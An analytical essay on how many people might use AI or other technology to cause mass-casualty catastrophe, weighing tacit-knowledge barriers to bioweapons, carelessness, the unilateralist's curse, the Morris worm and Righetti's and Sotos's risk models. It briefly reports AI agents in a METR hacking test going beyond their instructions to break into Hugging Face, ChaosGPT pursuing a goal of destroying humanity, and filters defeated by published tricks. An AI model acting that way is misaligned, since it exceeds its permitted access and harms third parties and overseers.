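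David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it: "They're busy." The same question applies to violent people of every kind. A large share of adults can get hold of a car, and almost anyone can start a fire. If even a modest number of them wanted to kill strangers, every large city would have attacks daily. Policing can't explain much of the calm, since nobody can watch every driver.

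A sceptic can try to use this to set an upper limit on how many people have the dangerous motive. Anyone willing to kill a million strangers would presumably be willing to kill ten. Few people kill ten when they easily could, so even fewer would kill a million. Unlike most claims about the apocalyptic residual, this one rests on the observable behaviour of people who already have the means to kill ten.

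The ceiling misses some people, though, because not everyone who would kill a million people has a reason to kill ten. Torres discusses negative utilitarians, who think morality aims to minimise suffering. Some versions of this view seem to favour painlessly ending all life, but a car attack would only add to the suffering. Torres thinks such people might become dangerous only once world-destroying technology is widely available. If so, we can't infer from their restraint today how they would behave with a more powerful weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that no violent group has openly adopted the doctrine. The ceiling may therefore miss very few people.

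A larger problem is that a rate of violence low enough for everyday life can still be too high when attackers have a worse weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people have access to a car and that each year one in a hundred million of them uses it to attack a crowd. If each of those ten attackers killed ten people, 100 people would die each year, which would hardly affect most people's safety. If each attacker instead had a weapon that killed a million, ten million people would die each year. Both sides can therefore accept Kurzman's observation as evidence that the motive is rare, but much of our safety from car attacks comes from how few people each attack kills.

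One can fairly answer that the ten attackers wouldn't all choose the worse weapon, for the reasons Amodei lists. The argument from cars therefore needs support from the argument about propensity.

### The skill that instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that biological weapons will remain hard to build. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, including DNA synthesis, gene editing and now AI, to put these weapons within reach of the untrained. In her account, the main obstacles in past programmes were acquiring tacit knowledge, the skill and know-how that people can't put fully into words, and joining many separate stages into one process, rather than getting access to technology.

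Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive written procedures to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't make the weapon from these alone, and production took five years. They learned what they were missing only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of testing, and even then the product differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site. If professionals with state funding and full instructions struggled this much, an amateur with a chatbot should expect to do far worse.

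Ouagrham-Gormley also disputes the claim that AI can supply the missing know-how. She argues that analysts who say this treat tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that somebody could write down, which is true of only some of it. An individual's skill can be partly unconscious, so that they can't describe it and others can learn it only by working alongside them for a long time. A team also has knowledge that no single member holds and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Other knowledge lies in how an organisation divides up and runs its work. She thinks a weapons programme needs all of this knowledge, and no individual can have it all.

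A beginner also doesn't know when the AI is wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley cites experiments in which AI-generated instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert couldn't have spotted. Even correct instructions would need adjusting to local conditions, which takes experience. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who are hiding can't easily share what they learn. She notes that the mere threat of an inspection or police activity has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and perhaps destroy part of their stock.

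Several other specialists share her doubts about AI. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found it young, often speculative and sometimes unclear about its methods. They concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. The paper first appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic measured the doubling or tripling of success that Amodei reports, so it can't show whether later models pose one. Vogel, in *AI and bio-threat assessments*, calls AI-enabled biological weapons a possible but "distant" concern.

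Arnold and Mauroni (2026), the most recent of these critics, have long experience of arms control and chemical and biological defence. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, they complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine. They want a proper threat assessment before the hypothetical danger draws attention away from existing ones. But they write that the concerns about AI "may be valid", so they disagree with Amodei more about priorities and standards of proof than about whether such an attack could happen.

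Some researchers think tacit knowledge is less mysterious than Ouagrham-Gormley suggests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, built a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, meant to probe hands-on knowledge. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio explained the result to Transformer by suggesting that people call such knowledge tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can.

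Götting's explanation counts against the idea that nobody can put this knowledge into words. It doesn't address manual skill, and a test taken by individuals can't measure what a team knows. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing many times. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before they can reliably move a small amount of liquid between containers. One reader with laboratory experience called her account a "slight exaggeration" and thought that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge were enough for most of the work. Trials that give beginners real laboratory tasks can test who is closer to the truth.

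Ouagrham-Gormley's historical examples also apply less well to contagious weapons. The Soviet plants were producing weapons for a state arsenal, and anthrax doesn't pass readily from person to person. An attacker whose weapon spread by itself wouldn't need an arsenal. They would still have to make the agent and keep it viable, so her argument partly holds, but the five years at Stepnogorsk are a doubtful guide to how long a smaller project would take.

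The barriers may also be temporary. *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, by Hiebert, quotes Jason Matheny, president of the research institute RAND, and his colleague Greg McKelvey, who wrote that the barriers "are falling apart". Olvera disagrees that this is happening now, but not that it could happen in the long run. Even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make expertise transferable in ways that it isn't today.

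Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist using AI, than about novices. A virologist already has much of the tacit knowledge and can tell good advice from bad. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that experts can make better use of AI and that it may help them diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its advice in the lab. Experts already face lower practical barriers, and we are protected mainly because they don't want to attack.

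### How many people could already do it

Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that "having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and more people have advanced training than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history.

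The strength of this evidence depends on how many of those people could have carried out a worse attack. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps one and a half to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started from a broader pool of 400,000 to 700,000 people but excluded more of them, such as those who can't use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. He estimated that about 1,000 people in academia have the necessary access, then lowered the figure to between 40 and 70 because one step is especially difficult. The two experts disagreed about how difficult that step is and whether colleagues would notice the work.

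Suppose that 30,000 people have been able to attack for 25 years and none has done so, which makes 750,000 person-years without an attack. If each person had a 1 in 250,000 chance of attacking each year, we would expect three attacks over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 per cent. The true figure is therefore probably lower than 1 in 250,000. If only 50 people had been able to attack, the same calculation over 1,250 person-years would rule out only yearly chances above about 1 in 400. The absence of attacks is therefore quite good evidence of restraint if Sharkey is right and many people have been able to attack, but almost no evidence if Montague is right and few have.

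The sceptics' arguments therefore offer competing explanations for the same evidence. The harder it is to make such a weapon, the fewer people have ever had the chance to refuse, and the less their restraint tells us about everyone else. Someone who thinks the need for tacit knowledge has kept the number of able people in the dozens can't also treat the lack of attacks as strong evidence about motive. Batalis acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held people back, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

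Even Sharkey's larger number describes people who completed years of scientific training. If Amodei is right that such training screens out many unstable people, people who gained the ability from AI would attack at a higher rate. And an annual chance of 1 in 250,000 per person, which is at the edge of what the larger estimate rules out, would mean about forty attacks a year among ten million able people.

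AI could eventually affect motive as well. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts might leave more people disgruntled and destabilised, and so increase the number interested in biological weapons. Kempkey and colleagues judge that capable AI agents will probably raise both the rate of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that attacks will become more severe, because AI help with planning leaves major physical obstacles in place. They assume that violent groups get access to such AI, and they predict only the direction of each change, so even a "likely" rise in attempts could be very small.

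## The case that carelessness matters more than malice

Careless people far outnumber malicious ones, and they could cause a disaster through curiosity, vanity, overconfidence or a slip. Torres calls a catastrophe that someone causes unintentionally "agential error" and one that someone causes deliberately "agential terror".

Torres's category of error includes some people who intended harm. A doomsday cult might accidentally release a pathogen before the day it had chosen. A state seeking power over its region might misjudge how many nuclear missiles it could fire without causing a nuclear winter. Critch and Tsimerman would class the state's mistake as intentional, because the state meant to kill someone. Whether error outweighs malice therefore depends partly on how one classifies people who planned a smaller crime. The argument is clearest for people who meant no harm.

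### The doomsday button

Torres imagines a world of ten billion people in which only 500 have access to a "doomsday button" that would cause total destruction. Each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Torres puts the chance that civilization collapses within a decade at 99 per cent.

The calculation is right if the mistakes are independent. Each person has a 0.99 chance of getting through the decade without pressing the button. The chance that all 500 do so is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.007, which leaves a 99.3 per cent chance that somebody presses it. On the same assumptions, the chance of disaster in the first year alone is about 40 per cent. The risk would fall to 1 per cent a decade only if each person's chance of a mistake over that time fell to about 1 in 50,000.

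Malice hardly matters in this scenario. If one person in a million wanted to press the button, the chance that the 500 included such a person would be about 1 in 2,000.

But Torres chose the 1 per cent for illustration, and the conclusion depends on it. Anyone who built such a button would presumably make accidents less likely by putting a cover on it and requiring two people to press it. The mistakes might not be independent either. If all 500 relied on the same faulty manual, they might all go wrong together or not at all, and in the extreme case the danger would be only 1 per cent a decade. Torres argues that such mistakes do happen, citing instrument failures and misread data that have brought the world very close to nuclear war. None of those incidents led to a war, so either other safeguards caught the mistakes or the world was lucky.

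Torres also worries about amateur biology. If even a small share of the 9.3 billion people expected by 2050 had home laboratories, hundreds of millions of hobbyists might be handling microbes with almost no oversight. Professionals make mistakes even under strict rules. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a bird flu strain that had killed 386 people since 2003. Torres reasons that hobbyists would do worse. They probably would if they worked with the same microbes, but most would have no reason to keep anything so dangerous, so one professional who handles a deadly virus every day may be a greater danger than a thousand careless amateurs who don't handle any.

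Careful experts can also cause disasters by mistake. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected their hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and had concluded that it would not. Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one. He has a separate category, the Type-0 vulnerability, for a technology that devastates civilization even though nobody involved wishes any harm and everyone has taken ordinary precautions. A few dozen well-trained people could cause such a disaster without mass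 access to the technology.

### Where curiosity becomes intent

Bostrom writes that some people would set off an easily made nuclear bomb "just to see what would happen". That description fits someone who believes that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery can destroy a city and wants to watch it happen. It also fits someone who thinks the idea is ridiculous and tries it in his garage to prove the point.

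The man in the garage is making a mistake, and good evidence would stop him. The other man knows he will kill a city full of people and goes ahead, which most people would call intent to kill even if the deaths are not his goal. Between the two are people who think it probably won't work, but might, and try it anyway, which lawyers call recklessness.

Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual by what people would do, so he doesn't need to separate carelessness from malice. But anyone who estimates the size of the danger from crime figures has to separate them. The rarity of car attacks doesn't show how many people would try a dangerous experiment because they thought it was safe.

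### The unilateralist's curse

People can also do harm after thinking hard about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the others' good judgement makes no difference because one person can act alone.

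A small example shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each scientist who could publish it estimates that value separately. The estimates are right on average, but their random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist publishes if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1 and happens about 16 per cent of the time. With N scientists, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^N.

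| Scientists able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards publishing. If the twenty scientists averaged their estimates, they would very probably get the right answer, but whether anyone publishes depends on the highest estimate.

In a large group, this can happen even when the decision is obviously terrible. If the true value were −5, a given person would get it wrong only about once in 3.5 million times, so in a group of ten almost never would anyone publish. Among a million people, the chance that somebody would is about 25 per cent. That figure assumes the bell curve holds far out in its tail, and real human judgement probably goes badly wrong more often than the curve implies.

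The Australian rabbit plague followed this pattern. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England because he wanted some hunting and a reminder of home. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

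Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should sometimes hold back even when their own judgement favours acting. Someone who finds that they alone want to act should suspect that they have made the largest mistake. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If the four scientists in the example followed that rule, the chance of publication would drop from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise calls it a mistake to think the curse afflicts agents as such. But to follow the rule, people need some idea of how many others could act, which is difficult when the others are strangers all over the world.

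People don't seem to follow the rule unprompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Everyone who could make an event happen had the same goal but different information. Participants often went ahead when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might have known more. Fear of being the only one to blame held some of them back, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Mass access would weaken that restraint, because many people could act and a lot of them would not know the stakes.

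Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own advice that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive respect for authority may have offset the curse in the past.

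The objection is convincing for newspapers and most of science, where a bad decision does limited damage and good decisions can make up for it. But no number of earlier successes would compensate for a single release of something that spreads and can't be recalled.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that computer network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice.

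Morris designed the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy, so that it wouldn't clog the machine with more. He worried that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines always report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. He released it on 2 November 1988, and machines around the country slowed down or crashed. When he realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late.

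Press reports said the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. *Computer Security*, a report to Congress (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), traced this figure to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected, a proportion somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. University experts had removed the worm from most sites within two days.

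Cornell's commission of inquiry called the worm's release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences", Tech Insider's *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reports. Morris declined to speak to the commission, so it could only guess at his reasons. It suggested that the worm came from "the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*. The appeal court upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to damage anything.

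The Morris worm is the best real example of the argument from carelessness, because a skilled person with no wish to destroy anything lost control of a program that spread by itself. But it also exposes a weakness in the argument, because Morris's lack of malice kept the damage low even though his mistake determined how far the worm spread. The worm destroyed no files and stole no data. Hoy and colleagues report experts' view that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files on every machine it reached, and a programmer named Bostic makes the same point in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. A careless person's good intentions would do much less to limit the harm from a contagious pathogen, which makes people ill whatever its maker intended.

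### A garden shed, a syringe and a chatbot

In the mid-1990s David Hahn, a teenage Boy Scout in Michigan, tried to build a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, in his mother's garden shed. Ken Silverstein told the story in Harper's Magazine in 1998. Hahn never came close to building a working reactor, but he collected enough radioactive material to contaminate the shed. He began to dismantle the experiment after his own radiation readings frightened him, and the Environmental Protection Agency later had to remove the shed as radioactive waste. The materials available to a teenager could not have sustained a chain reaction, so the danger remained local.

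Some biohackers, amateurs who experiment with biology outside institutions, use themselves as subjects. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold home genetics kits, injected himself in front of an audience with DNA meant to promote muscle growth. He wanted to show that ordinary people could edit their own genes. The injection had no visible effect, and the DNA couldn't spread to anyone else. The next year Zayner told The Atlantic that he regretted the stunt because he expected someone to get hurt eventually. Vanity is a plausible danger here, since audiences reward people for going further than the last person did.

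ChaosGPT, which appeared in April 2023, is harder to classify. An anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Vice reported that the program looked up powerful weapons on the web and posted about them on Twitter. The user published the results, so they presumably wanted attention. The harm was limited because the program could do little beyond searching and posting. The instruction, taken literally, expressed omnicidal intent, but the user probably had none. A program able to carry out the instruction would have done the same damage whether or not the user was joking.

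The three people and the anonymous prankster show that some people who hate nobody will still try things most others would leave alone, but these examples are too few to show how often carelessness leads to disaster.

### Who finishes the work

Careless people rarely finish long, difficult tasks. Someone too impatient to check their work is likely to ruin a laboratory project months before it becomes dangerous. Hahn was enthusiastic but never came close to building a reactor. Morris succeeded, but he was an experienced programmer whose project took only about a month.

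Would-be attackers also have the advantage of wanting the disaster, so when an attempt fails, they can look for the fault and try again. A careless person would have to cause it by accident while trying to do something else. Accidents therefore matter most where ordinary work already comes close to a catastrophe, as in research on dangerous viruses. Most chatbot users don't do such work, so it would be unreasonable to apply Torres's 1 per cent to all of them.

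AI agents could weaken this protection by supplying the skill and persistence that a careless or curious user lacks. The user would only have to describe a goal, and might never look at the steps the agent takes to reach it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents had gone beyond their instructions and broken into the company Hugging Face.

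A good agent might also prevent accidents, for example by pointing out to someone like Morris that his worm would copy itself far too often. AI could therefore increase the number of risky projects that people finish while making each one less likely to go wrong. Torres's writings are mixed on whether greater intelligence would help. The article with the doomsday button cites studies that link general intelligence to fewer accidents. *Agential Risks*, published the same year, notes that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, have also created most of the new dangers, and expresses doubt that even a superintelligent machine would make fewer serious mistakes.

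Refusals and filters based on detecting bad intentions will often miss careless people, who have honest reasons for what they ask. But careless people are easier to dissuade than malicious ones. Morris tried to stop his worm, Hahn began taking his experiment apart, and Zayner came to regret his injection. An earlier warning might have stopped any of them, whereas someone who wanted a disaster would have no reason to heed it.

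## Multiplying a tiny chance by millions of people

Sotos turned his forecast of thousands or millions of empowered actors into a formula for how long a technical civilization can expect to last. Its inputs are E, the number of empowered actors, and P, the probability that any one of them sets off a catastrophe in a given year.

As with Torres's doomsday button, if the E actors behave independently, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is (1 − P)^E, and the probability of y years without one is (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is the y at which this second probability falls to one half. When P is small, that is about 0.7/(E × P) years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7.

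Suppose there are 10,000 empowered actors (E), and each has a one in ten million chance (P) of causing a catastrophe in a year. The expected number of catastrophes is E × P, or 0.001 a year, so the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. In another of Sotos's cases, there are a million actors, each with a one in a billion chance, and the median survival time is about 700 years. The risk is the same in both cases because E × P is the same. If there were a million actors and P stayed at one in ten million, the median would be only seven years.

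Whether rarity still protects us therefore depends on how P changes as E grows. Amodei expects people who gain the ability from AI to be more dangerous on average than today's virologists, which would raise P. If hardly any of these people would ever try to use it, P would fall instead.

Sotos also applied the formula to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations. Half of the remaining civilizations would die out in each median survival time, so after 80 of them only one in 10^24 would be left. With a median of 700 years, that would take 56,000 years. E and P would have to stay constant throughout, which means no civilization could ever invent a good defence. The formula is easier to believe over a decade or two, though with AI, E may grow many times over even in a decade.

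### Counting the people who are able

Sotos estimated E for biotechnology by counting authors in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, because someone who has published research using the relevant techniques can probably use them again. With these counts, he calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries, even under optimistic assumptions about how few people would attack.

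Authorship is a poor measure of this ability. Biology papers often list as authors a statistician, a doctor who supplied samples and a professor who last worked at a bench twenty years ago. Counting authors also leaves out technicians, and scientists in companies or state laboratories who don't publish. Above all, few published techniques have anything to do with ending a civilization, so being good at them doesn't necessarily make someone a danger to the world.

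*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives some idea of the size of the error. Righetti, who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimated how many people could cause an epidemic on their own by making a known virus. He thinks about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment. He judges that about a fifth of them could do the laboratory work, and that about two thirds of that fifth could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. That is roughly one in seven or eight of the 150,000, so a count of qualified biologists would be several times too high. But he also thinks most of the people who could do it have no such doctorate, and many of them have presumably never published a paper. An author count therefore includes many people who aren't empowered actors and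 leaves out many who are.

This matters more with AI, because someone who gains the ability from a chatbot will not appear in PubMed at all.

### A thousand releases a year

Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) gave a similar explanation for why we haven't found aliens, a few years before Sotos. It argues that any community of organisms that builds rockets also has computers, and will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry. The community then destroys itself when some individual designs an omnicidal pathogen.

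As Sotos describes Cooper's model, ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen. That works out to 1,000 releases a year, and the civilization in the model lasts about 8,000 years. If every release could end civilization, Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of about six hours.

At that rate, 8,000 years would bring eight million releases. Nearly all of them must leave survivors, so the 8,000 years can only be the wait for extinction. Civilization would probably collapse much sooner. If one release in a thousand killed 15 per cent of the population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the world could expect a disaster of that size every year. For the average wait to be as long as a century, no more than one release in 100,000 could be that deadly. A collapse would leave fewer people and fewer working laboratories, so releases would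 presumably become rarer and extinction might take a long time to follow. Cooper's 8,000 years is the wait for the last person to die, so it isn't directly comparable with Sotos's decades or centuries, which are the wait for technical civilization to end.

### An invented example with AI

The same arithmetic works for AI users, although nobody knows most of the inputs. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users is real, and the other numbers in this example are invented:

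- Each year, one user in ten million forms a serious intent to cause a catastrophe, which makes 120 people.
- One per cent of them persist for as long as the project takes, which leaves 1.2 people.
- One per cent of those who persist succeed, which gives 0.012 attacks a year.

Over ten years, the expected number of attacks is 0.12, and the chance of at least one is about 11 per cent. If the intent were 100 times rarer, so that about one user worldwide formed it each year, the ten-year chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The table shows how much the result changes when the other inputs vary too.

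| Change to the inputs | Attacks expected per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 11% |
| Intent 100 times rarer | 0.00012 | 0.1% |
| Success 10 times more likely | 0.12 | 70% |
| Intent, persistence and success each 10 times more likely | 12 | Almost 100% |
| Intent, persistence and success each 10 times less likely | 0.000012 | 0.01% |

An error of a factor of ten in each of the three guesses can move the result from near certainty to one in 8,000, so we can't use the example to estimate how dangerous AI is. But a large number of users doesn't by itself mean the danger is high, because the three small fractions can easily offset it.

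The 1.2 billion is also too high as a starting point. Most users couldn't pay for a laboratory, and Righetti counts about 220 million people with the money to try. Some of the other invented inputs are closer to his. He assumes that among people who work for at least a month, the share who last a given number of months is about one divided by that number. So 32 per cent would last three months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. He based this on terrorist plots and a survey, and as a rough check he looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The biosecurity experts and forecasters in the survey expected would-be biological attackers to give up sooner, with only about 1 per cent lasting two years.

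If this is roughly right, AI could weaken the protection that comes from impatience by shortening projects, even if people were no more patient than before. Suppose an AI tutor cut a project from two years to three months. On Righetti's figures, the share of people who lasted long enough would rise eightfold, from 4 per cent to 32 per cent.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the number of attacks attempted each year, multiplied by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm it does. The chance of success is itself found by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, given that the earlier stages were completed. The paper warns that even a great deal of help with information may not raise this chance much while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed.

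Better information would help some people much more than others. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling one of them doubles the total, however small the others are. The benefit is limited because no stage can have a success rate above 100 per cent. Suppose an expert has a 50 per cent chance of getting the information right and a one in 1,000 chance with the physical work. Perfect information would only double the expert's overall chance, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. A beginner with the same chance at the physical work, but only a 1 per cent chance of getting the information right, would gain a hundredfold. Both would end up at one in 1,000, which is still low, and only progress with the physical stages could raise it further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that laboratory automation and other new tools may turn some of the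 physical barriers into problems of information.

AI could also change several of the inputs at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents tentative models of nine kinds of cyberattack, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. The number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause. If the same held for biological attacks, an estimate that changed only the number of people able to carry one out would be too low. The factors multiply, so doubling all four would make the risk sixteen times as large.

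### From 89,000 people to 981,000

Righetti's report uses judgements based on case studies, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and a survey instead of invented inputs. He considers only epidemics that one person or a very small group starts deliberately and that kill at least 10,000 people. His model multiplies the number of people by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles, the yearly chance that such a person would try, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths.

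He then imagines an AI that lets an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree complete the laboratory work and also gives satisfactory help with planning an attack. He assumes nobody adds new safeguards.

| | Baseline | With the imagined AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90 per cent interval for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
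| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

By Sotos's formula, the median wait for such an epidemic falls from about 460 years to about 66. Most of these epidemics would be far too small to end civilization, since Righetti's average is 2.5 million deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, made their own estimates with the same model. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which is slightly lower than Righetti's but a similar increase. Since they were reviewing his report, their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

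The number of people with the ability grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely to attack than biologists with doctorates. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million of those biologists who have the ability would make an attempt in a given year. For able people with a science or engineering degree the figure is 0.03 in a million, and for everyone else with the ability it is 0.01. He doubles the two lower figures in the AI scenario, because people may be readier to try something that they expect to work.

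If all 981,000 people attempted attacks at the biologists' rate, there would be about 0.3 attempts a year. He estimates that one in five attempts would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 6 per cent, nearly six times his figure. His central result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people with less training are less likely to attack.

### Whether the willing are less likely to be able

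Amodei suspects that skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death, while Righetti assumes that the most skilled people have the highest rate of attempts.

Suppose that 1 per cent of eight billion people are able to carry out an attack and one person in a million, or 8,000 people, is willing. The table shows how many of the willing are also able if they are a tenth as likely as other people to be able, equally likely, or ten times as likely.

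| Share of willing people who are able | Able and willing now | If everyone became able | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Amodei's direction) | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% (no connection) | 80 | 8,000 | 100 times |
| 10% (Righetti's direction) | 800 | 8,000 | 10 times |

The group ends up the same size in every row, so anyone who already knows how many people are willing can ignore the correlation. But it greatly affects predictions based on past attacks. If the historical rate were one serious attempt per century by people with the ability, giving everyone the ability would lead to ten attempts per year in the top row but only one per decade in the bottom row.

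The reasons Amodei and Righetti give are compatible, since Amodei's is about character and Righetti's is about opportunity. A trained biologist is more likely to think of using a virus, and someone with a 20 per cent chance of success after three months has more reason to start than someone with a 1 per cent chance after a year. He also mentions Ivins, the anthrax researcher.

Neither reason is very reassuring about people who gain the ability from AI. If experts have stayed peaceful because of their character, the newcomers lack that protection. If experts are more willing to attack because they have the opportunity, AI gives newcomers the same opportunity, and their rate of attack should rise towards the experts'. Righetti doubles the newcomers' rate to allow for this, but he has no data to show whether it should double or rise tenfold.

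### Copycats and shared safeguards

Sotos's formula treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's. But real attackers copy one another, as Amodei's remarks about fashions among killers suggest. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves, such as the one in the 2010s, when jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15. He also mentions some evidence that publicity won't always encourage attackers, because the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

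Copying can raise or lower the risk. In the invented example, an expected 0.12 attacks over ten years gave an 11 per cent chance of at least one. If attacks always came in groups of three and the expected total stayed the same, the expected number of groups would be 0.04, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent because the attacks would be concentrated in fewer decades. But copying usually adds attacks to those that would have happened anyway. A failed attempt that makes the news could raise P for everyone before anybody has succeeded.

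Shared safeguards also link attackers' chances of success, because a few companies run the models that most people use. A filter might stop each attacker with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. Another could stop every attacker in nine years out of ten but none in the tenth, because somebody has published a trick that defeats it. Both filters let through a tenth of the attacks on average.

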